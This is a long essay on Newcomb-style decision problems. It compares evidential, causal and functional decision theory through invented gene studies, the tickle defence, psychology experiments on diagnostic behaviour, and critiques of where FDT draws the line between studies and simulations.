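You know about the study and you are deliberating, so the middle row describes you best. By that row's figures, one-boxing is worth $520,000 and two-boxing $481,000, but its gap of 0.04 among 100 people is no evidence that the gene makes any difference to people who deliberate. If the gene made no difference and 50 of the 100 two-boxed, chance alone would split those 50 between carriers and non-carriers at least as unevenly as in the table about 84 percent of the time, since an exactly even split would occur only about 16 percent of the time.

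A larger study would help less than one might hope. To measure the gap to within 0.001 with 95 percent confidence, researchers would need *n* people in each choice group, where

1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = 0.001

The 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95 percent confidence, and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no trait that half the group has. The study would need about 1.9 million one-boxers and 1.9 million two-boxers who knew about the correlation and deliberated, which is probably more people than have ever thought carefully about Newcomb's problem.

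A gap that could be due to chance should not be treated as zero, because EDT has no rule for ignoring correlations that aren't statistically significant. You need your best estimate of the gap, which depends partly on what you believed before you saw the table. One commenter on *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* suggested that a player who doesn't know the predictor's method should assign probabilities to the possible methods and average over them. You can do the same with possible gaps. Suppose you are 95 percent sure that the gene has no influence on how deliberation ends, and you give the other 5 percent to a gap of 0.1. The data from the 100 deliberators hardly change these probabilities, because a gap of 0.04 in that sample is almost as likely on one hypothesis as on the other. Your expected gap is then about 0.005, which is five times the threshold, so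 EDT recommends one-boxing even though you think the gene is almost certainly irrelevant.

The gap could also run in the other direction, because carriers who hear about the study might overcorrect and one-box more often than non-carriers. If you also give 5 percent to a gap of −0.1, the two possibilities cancel and you should take both boxes. So for a reader of this study who is deliberating, EDT's recommendation depends on whether one remote possibility is slightly more likely than another. I don't think that is a strong case for either choice, and the advantage at stake is far smaller than the $799,000 in the original table.

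### Which participants are like you

Moving from the whole study to the 100 deliberators changed the answer, and you could narrow the group further. For example, you could look only at deliberators of your age, or at those who had studied decision theory. You belong to many groups with different frequencies, and you need a reason to use one of them. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. People in narrower groups resemble you more closely, but there are fewer of them. The narrowest group contains only you, and it provides no data because you have not yet chosen.

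A commenter on Oesterheld's post wondered whether to compare himself with everyone who takes one box, or only with those who do so reluctantly because they were persuaded by the argument from EDT. He thought that if the group consisted of molecule-for-molecule copies of you, you should do whatever made most of them win. But he said he was still confused about how to use a study of ordinary people.

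The reference class has to consist of people who shared your situation before they chose, some of whom then took one box and some both. Grudging one-boxers alone aren't enough, because EDT requires two probabilities and a group without two-boxers gives only f₁. For a grudging one-boxer, the right comparison is with people who felt the same reluctance and read the same arguments but took both boxes.

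If the gap is the same among tall people and short people, you lose nothing by ignoring your height. Knowledge of the study and the way a person reaches decisions may matter, because either could plausibly change how closely the choice follows the gene. Another commenter thought he had to "listen" to the participants only if they had similar information and made decisions in a similar way. If almost everyone in the data chose on a whim, or had never seen the results, he would feel free to take both boxes.

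Oesterheld replied that the correlation should hold for informed participants too, and that the researchers could tell every participant about an earlier study, even if they had to invent it. With that stipulation, all 1,000 participants belong in the row for people who knew and deliberated, and the gap that applies to you is 0.8. Two studies with identical totals can therefore support opposite choices, depending on what participants were told before choosing.

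### Screening off and the tickle defence

In a case that the philosopher Arif Ahmed discusses, you wake up to find that all your clocks have stopped, and you wonder whether to run to work. Running would give you no new evidence about the time, even though most people who run to work are already late. Most of them run because they have seen the time, and you know that you haven't.

Statisticians say that one fact screens off a correlation when, once you know that fact, one of the correlated events gives you no more information about the other. For a gene G, an act A and a known fact F, the condition is

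P(G | A, F) = P(G | F)

A second invented study shows how this could happen with the two-boxing gene. Researchers recruit 1,000 new people, again half of them carriers, and tell them about the first study before they choose. Before hearing the result, 450 carriers and 50 non-carriers feel inclined to take both boxes. Four in five of these people then switch to one box, and carriers switch at the same rate as non-carriers.

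| First inclination | Final choice | Carriers | Non-carriers | Boxes that are full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| Two-box | One-box | 360 | 40 | 10% |
| Two-box | Two-box | 90 | 10 | 10% |

If you look only at the final choices, the correlation is weaker but still strong. About 54 percent of the one-boxers (490 of 900) have a full box, compared with 10 percent of the two-boxers. An agent who doesn't know her first inclination would value one-boxing at about $544,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, so she would one-box.

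If you instead remember wanting both boxes, you belong in one of the last two rows. The box is full in 10 percent of cases in each row, so your expected payoff is $100,000 from one-boxing and $101,000 from two-boxing. Your inclination is already evidence that you have the unfavorable genes, and acting against it doesn't make that any less likely. The people in the second row, who wanted both boxes but took only one, gave up $1,000 each and were no more likely to find the million than those who took both.

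If the predictor had simulated its players, all 400 grudging one-boxers would have found the box full, because their simulations would have changed their minds too. When a prediction depends on anything that happens after a player's first inclination, the player's choice is still evidence about the prediction, even if you already know the inclination.

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this kind of reasoning into a general defence of EDT in the early 1980s. It is known as the tickle defence because a hidden condition might cause a "tickle", an urge that the agent can notice before she acts. Eells assumed that the condition influences a rational agent's act only by giving her certain beliefs and desires, that she knows what those beliefs and desires are, and that she chooses rationally in light of them. A carrier and a non-carrier with the same beliefs and desires would therefore choose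 alike. So once the agent has identified her beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about whether she has the condition.

If the assumptions hold, EDT agrees with CDT whenever the hidden condition works through felt desires. Someone who wants to chew gum has already learned what she can about her genes from that desire, so she might as well chew. Oesterheld thinks people may judge the medical stories differently from his own because they tacitly assume such a "tickle". Readers picture the chewing-gum gene as producing a craving that knowledge of the study could easily override, rather than as changing anyone's opinion of decision theory.

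### A gene that works through your reasoning

The two-boxing gene might change that. How it works is unknown, and Oesterheld suggested that besides producing an urge, it could make carriers feel certain that they don't have it, affect how they interpret studies of the gene, or make them comfortable with "decision theories whose names start with 'C'". A carrier would notice that the dominance argument seemed correct, rather than a craving for the second box, and a non-carrier who finds the argument correct notices the same thing.

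The numbers change if the gene acts only when people think the matter over. Say 500 people, half of them carriers, all start out inclined to two-box. After thinking it over, 90 percent of the carriers stay with two-boxing, and 90 percent of the non-carriers switch to one-boxing. Then 225 of the 250 one-boxers have a full box, but only 25 of the 250 two-boxers do. Knowing your first inclination doesn't help, because everyone in the group had the same one, and the gap is back at 0.8.

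A defender of EDT could look for the tickle later in deliberation. Once an argument has persuaded you, you know that it has, and you can treat that as evidence about your genes before you touch a box. Eells allowed for a preliminary decision of this kind. An agent who notices that she is leaning toward both boxes concludes that she probably has the gene and that the opaque box is probably empty, so she should take both to get the $1,000. An agent who leans toward one box concludes that the opaque box is probably full. But if her leaning has already given her all the evidence her choice could give, she will probably get the million either way, so she should also take both.

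Oesterheld ruled this out by stipulating that preliminary decisions are irrelevant and that you don't know which gene you have until you act. If the agent who was leaning toward one box takes both at the last moment, the gene may have caused the switch. Someone who does take one box can be fairly confident that she lacks the gene, because people who have it usually take both.

Settling this argument requires data, because it depends on a frequency. Researchers could ask each participant, a minute before she chooses, which way she is leaning, then compare people who reported the same leaning. If those who two-boxed carry the gene no more often than those who one-boxed, the leaning screens off the choice from the gene and the tickle defence succeeds. If they carry it more often, introspection missed some influence on the choice, and an evidential agent should take the remaining difference in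 gene frequency into account.

One commenter gave a shorter argument for expecting the gap to disappear. He imagined a player who doesn't know whether her world has the million, and who one-boxes because people in worlds with the million tend to. If that reasoning worked, she would follow it in either world, so her choice would no longer indicate which one she was in. Another commenter replied that he himself could reason like the player and still be right, because the one-boxing gene would be what made him reason that way.

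Which commenter is right depends on whether the gene affects how persuasive people find the argument for one-boxing. If carriers and non-carriers find it equally persuasive, as in the second study above, then a convinced player's one-boxing is no evidence that she lacks the gene. If carriers tend to find it unpersuasive, then being convinced is evidence that she lacks it. The second commenter's view requires the gene to govern which arguments people accept. That is a strong assumption about a gene, but a correlation of 99.9 percent among careful reasoners would suggest it.

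In the most extreme case, everyone with the gene two-boxes and everyone without it one-boxes, whatever they have read. One commenter thought one-boxing was obviously right in that case but saw no point in recommending it, since people's genes would determine their choice. Another replied that a chess program is just as predictable, yet it would play badly if it stopped looking ahead because its move was already settled. The reply seems correct, because the gene can produce its effect through deliberation, and a person who skips deliberating may choose worse.

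### What people do when they hear of a correlation

Psychologists have tested whether people change their behaviour once they believe it reveals something about them. For *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water, once before and once after exercise. The students believed they were in a study of the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics", according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023). Between the two immersions, they heard that a change in their tolerance would show what type of heart they had. Some heard that people with the healthier type tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and others heard the opposite.

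Holding an arm in cold water doesn't change what type of heart a person has, yet the students tended to shift their tolerance in whichever direction meant good news. In a Stanford University News Service account of the research, Tversky described this as trying to influence the diagnosis, and said there was evidence that people had deceived themselves into believing they weren't trying.

The result suggests that hearing of a correlation, as a reader of the gene study does, can give everyone a new motive to perform the favourable act, whatever their hidden condition. If carriers and non-carriers respond to the motive equally, the favourable act becomes weaker evidence, as it did in the second invented study, where f₁ fell from 90 to 54 percent. The self-deception also raises a problem for the tickle defence, because Eells assumed that a rational agent knows her own desires, and some of these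 students apparently did not know why they had kept their arms in the water or taken them out.

*Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, 2010) later reported four experiments on when this happens. People tracked dots as quickly as they could and were told that speed indicated either above-average or below-average intelligence. They deceived themselves only when the feedback on their speed was vague, not when it gave precise values. How long a person can "tolerate" cold water is also vague, which may have made it easier for the students to misread their own efforts. Taking one box or two is a precise act, so a player would find it hard to deceive herself about which boxes she took, though she might still be wrong about her reason.

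Some psychologists doubt that people deceive themselves in such cases. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes an influential view that apparent self-deception is ordinary judgement biased by what a person wants to be true. On that view, the students may simply have misjudged how much the cold hurt. Either way, introspection would have given them a poor estimate of what was motivating them.

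The cold-water students had no sum of money to weigh against the good news. Robinson, Sloman and colleagues (2010) came closer to the structure of the gene problem in *Causality in Solving Economic Problems*. They gave six short business scenarios to 116 undergraduates and excluded five students for ignoring the instructions or joking. In one scenario, the student works for the Bank of Japan and must buy dollars or euros, while a competitor must also buy one or the other.

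| | Competitor buys dollars | Competitor buys euros |
|---|---|---|
| You buy dollars | $1 billion | $50 million |
| You buy euros | $1.2 billion | $100 million |

Buying euros pays more whatever the competitor does, so it corresponds to two-boxing. But in every scenario, the competitor's choice had matched the student's 90 percent of the time. An evidential agent would expect $905 million from dollars and $210 million from euros, and would buy dollars.

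The explanation for the match varied. In some scenarios the competitor waited to see the student's choice and based its own on it. In others both sides chose independently using the same economic data, a common cause like the gene. The students picked the dominant option 51 percent of the time when their choice influenced the competitor, 64 percent when there was a common cause, and 66 percent when the scenario gave no explanation.

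So people pay attention to where a correlation comes from, although 36 percent of choices still went against dominance when there was a common cause. The difference was much larger when Robinson and colleagues sorted the students by the reasons they wrote down. In the two scenarios without an explanation, students who assumed a common cause took the dominant option 94 and 82 percent of the time. Those who assumed they could influence the competitor took it 12 and 4 percent of the time. Since these students supplied their own assumptions, some may have picked an option first and justified it afterwards.

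In experiments with Newcomb's problem itself, the description of the predictor and the questions around it may matter a great deal. In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Tversky told people that a computer program had predicted their choice from a database of earlier choices, which is effectively a population study. The program was fictitious. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that 26 of the 40 participants took one box and 14 took both. Shafir and Tversky attributed the one-boxing to quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence something, even though they would deny that they can.

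*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* then describes two larger experiments, set on a game show. A machine predicts whether the contestant will refuse an offer of $1,000. It has made two million predictions without a mistake. If it predicts a refusal, $1 million goes into her bank account before the show. Refusing the offer corresponds to one-boxing.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
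|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 343 | 320 |
| People left after exclusions | 99 | 92 |
| One-boxed | 84 (84.8%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| Two-boxed | 15 (15.2%) | 61 (66.3%) |

The second version added a sentence explaining that the machine collected its information before the contestant arrived. It also asked four comprehension questions instead of two, which drew attention to what happens when the machine is wrong, and it recruited people through a different website. The paper attributes most of the change in results to the extra questions, because Shafir and Tversky had also described how the prediction worked and still found a majority of one-boxers. That is plausible, but the experiment changed all three things at once, so it can't separate their effects. Both experiments excluded about 71 percent of the people who signed up, many for misunderstanding the task, so the results describe an unusually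 attentive minority.

The swing from 85 to 34 percent suggests that the right reference class for a gene study may depend on how the problem was worded. Suppose the two-boxing gene works by making people less likely to believe that their choice affects the money. The gene might predict choices well among people who read the first description, because many of those without the gene held this belief. It might predict almost nothing among people who had just answered questions about what happens if the machine is wrong. To apply the study to herself, a player would need to know whom the researchers tested and how they worded the problem.

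None of these experimenters measured a marker. The heart types were part of a cover story, Shafir and Tversky's program made no predictions, and nobody tested the game-show contestants for anything that correlated with their choices. The experiments are evidence that people respond to news of a correlation, and that the response depends on how they explain it to themselves. They don't show whether carriers and non-carriers of a real marker would respond alike, and whether the correlation survives depends on that.

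A direct test would measure the marker in everyone, tell a random half about the correlation, and then compare the halves. In each half, researchers would measure the gap in the marker's frequency between people who made one choice and people who made the other. With 1,000 people in each half, evenly divided between the two choices, they could measure each gap to within about 0.06. That is precise enough to show a correlation of 0.8 falling sharply among the people who knew of it. But an evidential agent needs to know whether the remaining gap is above 0.001, and the margin of error is about 60 times that. She would still have to rely on her beliefs about how the marker works and whether the participants had reasoned as she does.

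## How to judge whether a study's participants run your decision procedure

An agent who follows a logical decision theory wants to know whether a study's participants used the decision procedure she is using now. Knowing that their choices tend to match hers would be enough for an evidential agent, but not for her.

### Whether a study can do the work of a simulation

A commenter on *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* noticed that the gene may affect which decision theory its carriers use. If you follow TDT, you probably have whatever gene leads people to follow TDT, but you may not know whether it is a one-boxing or a two-boxing gene, since that depends on what TDT recommends. If TDT recommends one box, its followers have the one-boxing gene and could safely take both. But if TDT recommends taking both for that reason, its followers have the two-boxing gene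 and their opaque boxes are empty. The commenter was inclined to one-box, because settling what TDT recommends would also settle which kind of gene he had.

Oesterheld asked whether checking for the gene was supposed to be something like a simulation. The commenter answered that the study, not the gene test, took the simulation's place. The study could do so only if its participants had information similar to his and made decisions in a similar way, so it mattered whether they were good decision-makers.

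Oesterheld agreed that the participants had to be similar enough to the player for the study to apply, but he had two objections to calling the study a simulation. First, the studies in ordinary medical Newcomb problems would also be simulations to some degree, so a TDT agent might have to give up chewing gum. Second, he found the idea of the computation that an agent implements vague, and he wondered whether TDT would turn into EDT if that idea could cover a study of other people.

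The commenter replied that evidential decision theory and TDT are very similar whenever the evidence concerns the unknown output of your own procedure. Both try to "join the winning team". An evidential agent picks the action typical of the winners, while a TDT agent does so only where taking the action is the same as being on the team. For example, most people without throat abscesses don't chew gum, but giving up gum doesn't make you someone who lacks the gene.

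This addresses the worry about EDT better than the worry about medical studies. Yudkowsky and Soares make a remark about the smoking lesion that helps with the second worry. If everyone in a population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. An agent who follows EDT and finds such a correlation must therefore be living among people who decide differently from her.

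The same reasoning applies to any study whose participants made different choices. People who run the same procedure on the same input make the same choice, unless the procedure includes something like a coin toss. So if a study finds both chewers and abstainers, some of them were not running your procedure on your input.

The results set an upper limit on how many participants ran your decision procedure. In the first hypothetical study of the two-boxing gene, 450 of the 500 carriers took both boxes and 50 took one. At most 50 carriers ran your procedure on your input if it outputs "one-box", and at most 450 did if it outputs "two-box". Oesterheld was therefore right that a medical study could be a simulation of you "to some degree", but the degree could be anything from most of the participants to none.

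### Other people as imperfect copies

The idea that another person can take the place of a simulation is older than the logical decision theories. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) imagined two people in separate rooms, each of whom may take $1,000 or leave it. Each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the thousand. In Newcomb's problem, you receive the million if and only if a predictor expects you to leave your thousand.

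Lewis thought this difference was superficial. A prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on it. No one even has to make a prediction, provided the money depends on some process that could have been the basis for one. The best such process is simulation, in which someone puts a replica of you in a replica of your situation and sees what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or even beads on an abacus. But the easiest replica to find is another person in your predicament, such as the other prisoner.

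Other people are usually poor replicas, but even a poor replica can have some predictive power. EDT recommends leaving the thousand when the chance that an agent's partner chooses as she does, averaged over her two options, exceeds 0.5005. Gardner's correspondents found the same threshold for the predictor. Below it, EDT and CDT both recommend taking the thousand.

Even if each participant in a study is a poor replica of you, the majority's choice can predict yours much better than any one participant's can. Suppose each of 1,001 participants has a 51 percent chance of choosing as you do, independently of the others once your choice is fixed. The majority will then choose as you do about 74 percent of the time. A predictor that fills your box according to the majority's choice could therefore be well above Lewis's threshold.

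Lewis would take the thousand however alike the partners were, and both boxes however reliable the predictor was, because his choice doesn't affect whether he gets the million. His argument that the two problems are the same gives a convinced two-boxer no reason to change his mind. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez later disputed that the problems are the same, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defended Lewis against him.

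Lewis's test depends only on how likely two people are to choose alike, whatever the reason. He observed in a footnote that partners may be alike because both are rational or because both are prone to the same sorts of irrationality. Either kind of likeness counts for an evidential agent. An agent who follows a logical decision theory can't count people who share an irrational impulse with her if the impulse plays no part in how she is deciding now.

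### The same function on the same input

Two systems are logically dependent only if they compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

Whether a participant runs your decision procedure depends on the input as much as the function. In the formula for FDT, the agent sets the output of FDT(P, G, x), where P is her probabilities, G is her graph and x is her observations. If any of these changes, she is setting a different variable.

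Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that both boxes are full. The agent's graph has one variable for what she does on seeing the million and another for what she does on seeing an empty box. She sets only the variable that matches what she actually sees, and she has a probability for the other, much as she would for somebody else's choice. So even her own choice in slightly different circumstances doesn't automatically change with the choice she is making.

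Other accounts of the theory also include a great deal in the input. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) treat an agent as an instance of an algorithm combined with her degrees of belief and her utilities. In *New paper* (2017), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the function's input is the state of the world described in the problem. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), it is the whole structure of the problem.

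Yudkowsky and Soares don't apply this condition literally, which would disqualify every participant in every study because each has a different name and memories. Yudkowsky and Soares allow their calculators to differ in design, and they also describe a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who need only reason in the same way from the same considerations.

A more workable condition is that the inputs match in every respect the procedure uses. A clerk working out income tax sees the name on each form, but calculates the same tax for any two people with the same income and deductions. Your name is also part of your situation when you face the boxes, but unless your procedure uses it, a participant with a different name can still run your procedure on relevantly the same input.

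This reading requires much judgement, because the theory has no rule for deciding which differences are relevant. But you can ask whether each difference would ever change the output of the procedure you are using.

### What to check

Two people who both one-box may have used different procedures. The test is whether a participant would have chosen differently if your procedure had given a different output. Choices in related problems can help to tell procedures apart. Evidential and functional agents both one-box in the standard problem, but when both boxes are transparent and full, the evidential agent takes both because she can already see the million, while the functional agent leaves the $1,000. Asking participants about the transparent version as well could therefore separate the two groups. Written explanations would also help, although people may invent their reasons after choosing.

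Participants must have known everything you know that bears on the choice. Suppose the predictor fills your box if most participants one-boxed, and you read in a journal that most of them did, so you know the box is full. The participants couldn't have known the study's result, because it was still under way when they chose. Your procedure therefore has an input that theirs lacked. Its output on that input makes no difference to what they did, so a functional agent should take both boxes. If the predictor had instead simulated her reading the journal, and filled the box only if she one-boxed in the simulation, she should one-box.

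The decision procedure takes a person's beliefs as input, whether or not they are true. Participants who believe in an invented earlier study can therefore have the same input as someone who reads about a real one. But if you learn that the researchers invented the study, you know something the participants didn't, and you may start to doubt what the researchers have told you.

**The stakes.** The same procedure can give different answers for different sums. Suppose a predictor simulates each player and is right 80 percent of the time, whichever choice she makes. With $1,000,000 at stake, a functional agent one-boxes. If the opaque box can hold only $1,500, she calculates

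One-box: 0.8 × $1,500 = $1,200

Two-box: 0.2 × $1,500 + $1,000 = $1,300

and takes both. A study with small prizes could therefore include many people who run your procedure and still tell you nothing about its output on your problem.

The stakes also include what people want. In the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an agent with the lesion enjoys smoking and an agent without it dislikes smoking by an amount worth $1. They treat these as two decision functions, and setting the output of one doesn't change the output of the other. The $1 difference matters here because it is enough to make the agent without the lesion refrain from smoking. In Newcomb's problem, where the two most likely outcomes differ by $999,000, a $1 difference would hardly ever change anyone's choice.

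**Knowledge of the study.** A participant who had never heard of a study had no reason to think that the contents of her box depended on how other people chose, so if she runs your procedure, she ran it on a different problem. If the researchers used simulations to fill the boxes, participants who run your procedure also had a strong reason to one-box that you may not have. The first people ever to play can't have faced a predictor that relied on earlier players, so they fail this check unless the researchers deceived them, but a second round of players could pass it.

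### How many participants must share your procedure

Participants who pass all these checks may still be too few to affect whether your opaque box is filled. Suppose the predictor puts you in a class of a million participants and fills the box if more than half of them one-boxed. The class might be people with a certain gene or, as in the philosopher William MacAskill's case of Scots and English players, people of one nationality. You don't know how the participants chose overall. A share *s* of them ran your procedure on relevantly the same input. The rest one-box 48 percent of the time, whatever your procedure outputs.

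If your procedure outputs "one-box", the proportion of one-boxers in the class is

s + 0.48(1 − s)

If it outputs "two-box", the proportion is only 0.48(1 − s), which is below half for every value of *s*. The output therefore decides what is in the box when the first proportion is above half:

s + 0.48(1 − s) > 0.5

0.52s > 0.02

s > 0.038

| Share running your procedure | One-boxers if it outputs "one-box" | One-boxers if it outputs "two-box" | You get by one-boxing | You get by two-boxing |
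|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.2% | 43.2% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | 48.5% | 47.5% | $0 | $1,000 |

So you should one-box if 10 percent of the class run your procedure and two-box if only 1 percent do. In the second case, your procedure's output still changes 10,000 people's choices, but that isn't enough to produce a majority.

The cutoff is this low because the other participants are almost evenly divided. If 40 percent of them one-box, *s* must be above 16.7 percent, and if 10 percent do, it must be above 44.4 percent. The cutoff is also 16.7 percent if 60 percent of them one-box, but in that case the box is full unless the people who share your procedure two-box and bring the share of one-boxers below half.

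You will rarely know *s*. Let *d* be your probability that the output of your procedure decides what is in the box, and let *q* be your probability that the box is full either way. Then

One-box: (q + d) × $1,000,000

Two-box: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

and one-boxing is better whenever *d* is above 0.001. Suppose you are 98 percent sure that only 1 percent of the class run your procedure, and you give the other 2 percent to a share of 10 percent. Then *d* is 0.02, and one-boxing is better by $19,000 on average. To justify taking both boxes, you would have to be at least 99.9 percent sure that your procedure makes no difference. Few people could be that sure when it is so unclear what counts as the same procedure.

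The size of the class also matters. Among a million people, chance hardly affects the percentage. With only 1,000 participants, the number of one-boxers among those who don't share your procedure would typically vary by about 16 in either direction. If ten participants (1 percent) ran your procedure, they would decide the result about 11 percent of the time. Even one would decide it about 1 percent of the time, which is ten times the threshold.

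This is close to the earlier calculation for a causal agent who might be a subject in the study, except that a functional agent can know she isn't a subject. She also doesn't need to care about the later player's money from some other role, because she is the later player. She does need at least a small probability that one of the subjects was running her procedure and that the vote could be close enough for this to matter.

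### Where functional and evidential agents disagree

The functional and evidential thresholds are both 0.001, but in EDT the threshold applies to the gap between f₁ and f₂, the two chances of a full box, rather than to *d*. That gap and *d* can differ when participants match your choices for reasons unrelated to your procedure.

Suppose everyone in your class grew up in your home town and chose on impulse, so nobody ran your procedure. Half of all towns have a mineral in the water that makes people uneasy about touching transparent boxes. In towns with the mineral, 55 percent of impulsive people one-box, compared with 45 percent in other towns. The mineral also makes the argument for one-boxing seem slightly better to people who deliberate. Sixty percent of them one-box if they grew up with it, and 50 percent if they didn't. You are deliberating and don't know which kind of town you come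 from.

The box is full if your town had the mineral. An evidential agent who applies these figures to herself calculates

P(mineral | one-box) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 0.545

P(mineral | two-box) = 0.20 / 0.45 ≈ 0.444

One-boxing is therefore worth about $545,000 to her and two-boxing about $445,000. If she could tell before choosing how much the mineral had swayed her, the tickle defence might remove this gap. A functional agent reasons that no output of her decision procedure would have changed the water or her neighbours' choices. The probability of a full box is 50 percent either way, so she values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000, and takes both boxes.

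Two commenters on *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* disagreed about this. One said that your decision can't "logically influence" whether you have the two-boxing gene. The other replied that if the gene and the choice always go together, then taking one box logically implies that you have the one-boxing gene. The implication is valid, but it doesn't make the gene logically depend on the choice. If you know that the calculators in Paris and Tokyo are the same colour, you can infer the colour of one from the colour of the other, but buying a green one in Paris doesn't change the one in Tokyo.

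A third commenter pointed out that the forecast does depend on your procedure's output in one case, when the gene determines whether you use TDT and the predictor knows what TDT recommends. A TDT agent should then one-box, even if the predictor learned what TDT recommends only by watching TDT agents in a study.

The disagreement with EDT also extends to agents who know their own motives. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter only if she either has no termites and will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be excellent evidence that the house is sound, so an evidential agent pays, even if she knows her own motives perfectly. A functional agent refuses, because the output of her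 procedure affects when she receives the letter but not whether she has termites. MIRI makes the same comparison and notes that defenders of EDT can modify it to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, but can't use those modifications to avoid paying here.

So TDT and its successors don't turn into EDT just because they count some participants as runs of the agent's procedure. An evidential version of FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares mention, might come closer to EDT. Its agent would condition on her decision function having a certain output, instead of on her act. She might then treat a participant who reasons almost as she does as evidence about that output, without having to decide whether they run the same function. Nobody had worked out the probabilities this would require. She would have to condition on each possible output in turn, and all but one of the statements she conditions on are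 logically false.

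## How to test a proposed line between studies and simulations

Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory (FDT) all need a line between forecasts that depend on your decision procedure and forecasts that merely correlate with your choice. FDT draws the line around processes that compute the same function as you. Some critics think this is the wrong place, and others doubt that anyone can draw the line. You can test a proposed line by checking which predictors it leaves out, what happens when a case moves gradually across it, and whether adding a simulation that doesn't affect the results changes the advice.

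### Which predictors the line leaves out

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill objects that FDT doesn't account for most predictors. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, or how you have acted in the past. It might paint the transparent box green because green is your favourite colour and you'll struggle not to pick it up. None of these predictors runs your algorithm, but each can predict your choice better than chance, which is enough to create a Newcomb problem. So an agent following FDT would take both boxes in most Newcomb problems, even though the intuition in favour of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory.

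MacAskill considered some replies that a defender of FDT could make. The defender could count algorithms that are similar to yours, but this doesn't help when the predictor knows only your nationality. The defender could say that the forecast still depends on your decision, but nobody can check this without an account of the dependence, and until there is one, FDT is "a promissory note". Or the defender could accept two-boxing in these cases, as Abram Demski had suggested in a comment on a draft. MacAskill answered that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation or some other method.

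The nationality example needs another detail before it counts against FDT. A Scot who knows the rule should take both boxes even under EDT, as with the predictor that filled the box for every accountant. The two theories can disagree only if she is unsure of the rule or of her own group. But if she is unsure of the rule, she can't exclude a method that depends on her procedure, and an agent following FDT one-boxes if the probability that her procedure decides the contents exceeds 0.001. MacAskill's claim about most Newcomb problems therefore holds only for players who are almost certain how the predictor works, or for much smaller prizes, which raise that threshold.

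In his published comments, Demski agreed that theories like FDT seem to two-box more often than they should, and he treated fixing this as a requirement for any future account of logical dependence. But he doubted that anyone should one-box against predictors as crude as these. The version with transparent boxes is a Newcomb problem for a functional agent but not for an evidential one, so he saw no reason why there shouldn't be other problems where the reverse is true.

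Demski also thought that nationality might have a logical link to your choice after all. Suppose you are a Scot who two-boxes for a reason connected to a fairy tale that 10 percent of Scots read as children. If you had one-boxed, those 10 percent might have one-boxed too. He conceded that this might not change the forecast. As with the class of a million participants, that depends on how evenly the others are divided.

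Whether the fairy tale creates a logical link depends on how it influenced its readers. If it gave them an argument about money and greed that you and they now weigh in the same way, your procedure and theirs could be the same in the respects that matter. If it only left them with a fondness for transparent boxes, it is a common cause like a gene, and they would have kept that fondness whatever you decided. The figures for Scots could be identical in both cases, so you would have to ask some Scots why they chose as they did.

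You can test a line for coverage by checking whether your reason for one-boxing applies to each of the four methods of prediction. If you one-box because one-boxers usually end up richer, that reason applies to predictions based on nationality as much as to simulations, so you can't consistently accept a line that leaves nationality out. If you one-box because a copy of you can't choose differently from you, that reason doesn't apply to nationality.

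### What happens near the line

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes abruptly at the line. Imagine a physical process, like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, that inclines people to one-box and also puts money in their opaque boxes. Nobody predicts anything, so a functional agent two-boxes. Now suppose an observer examines this process, sees that it will make someone one-box, and puts the money in her box. MacAskill expects a functional agent to one-box here because somebody is predicting her choice, and he asks why it should matter that the influence passes through an observer. The observer might understand what it is doing fully, partly or not at all, and FDT's advice would have to flip somewhere on that scale.

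He then removes the observer and gradually makes the process itself more complicated and more like an agent. At some point, a tiny change in its physical make-up would determine whether you should take one box or two.

A defender can reject the first version. An observer who only observes the process is like the predictor that Oesterheld removed from his causal graph, and a functional agent can two-box whether or not the observer is there. The second version is harder to reject, because a process that slowly comes to reproduce your reasoning has to start counting as a simulation at some point.

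Demski replied that all decision theories have thresholds. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a very small change can reverse the advice. CDT's advice can even flip while every correlation stays the same. For example, suppose that with probability *c* someone waits until you have chosen and then fills the opaque box if you one-boxed. Otherwise a perfect predictor fills it or leaves it empty beforehand. The contents match your choice either way. For a causal agent, the advantage of one-boxing is

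c × $1,000,000 − $1,000

so she should take both boxes when *c* is 0.0009 and one box when it is 0.0011.

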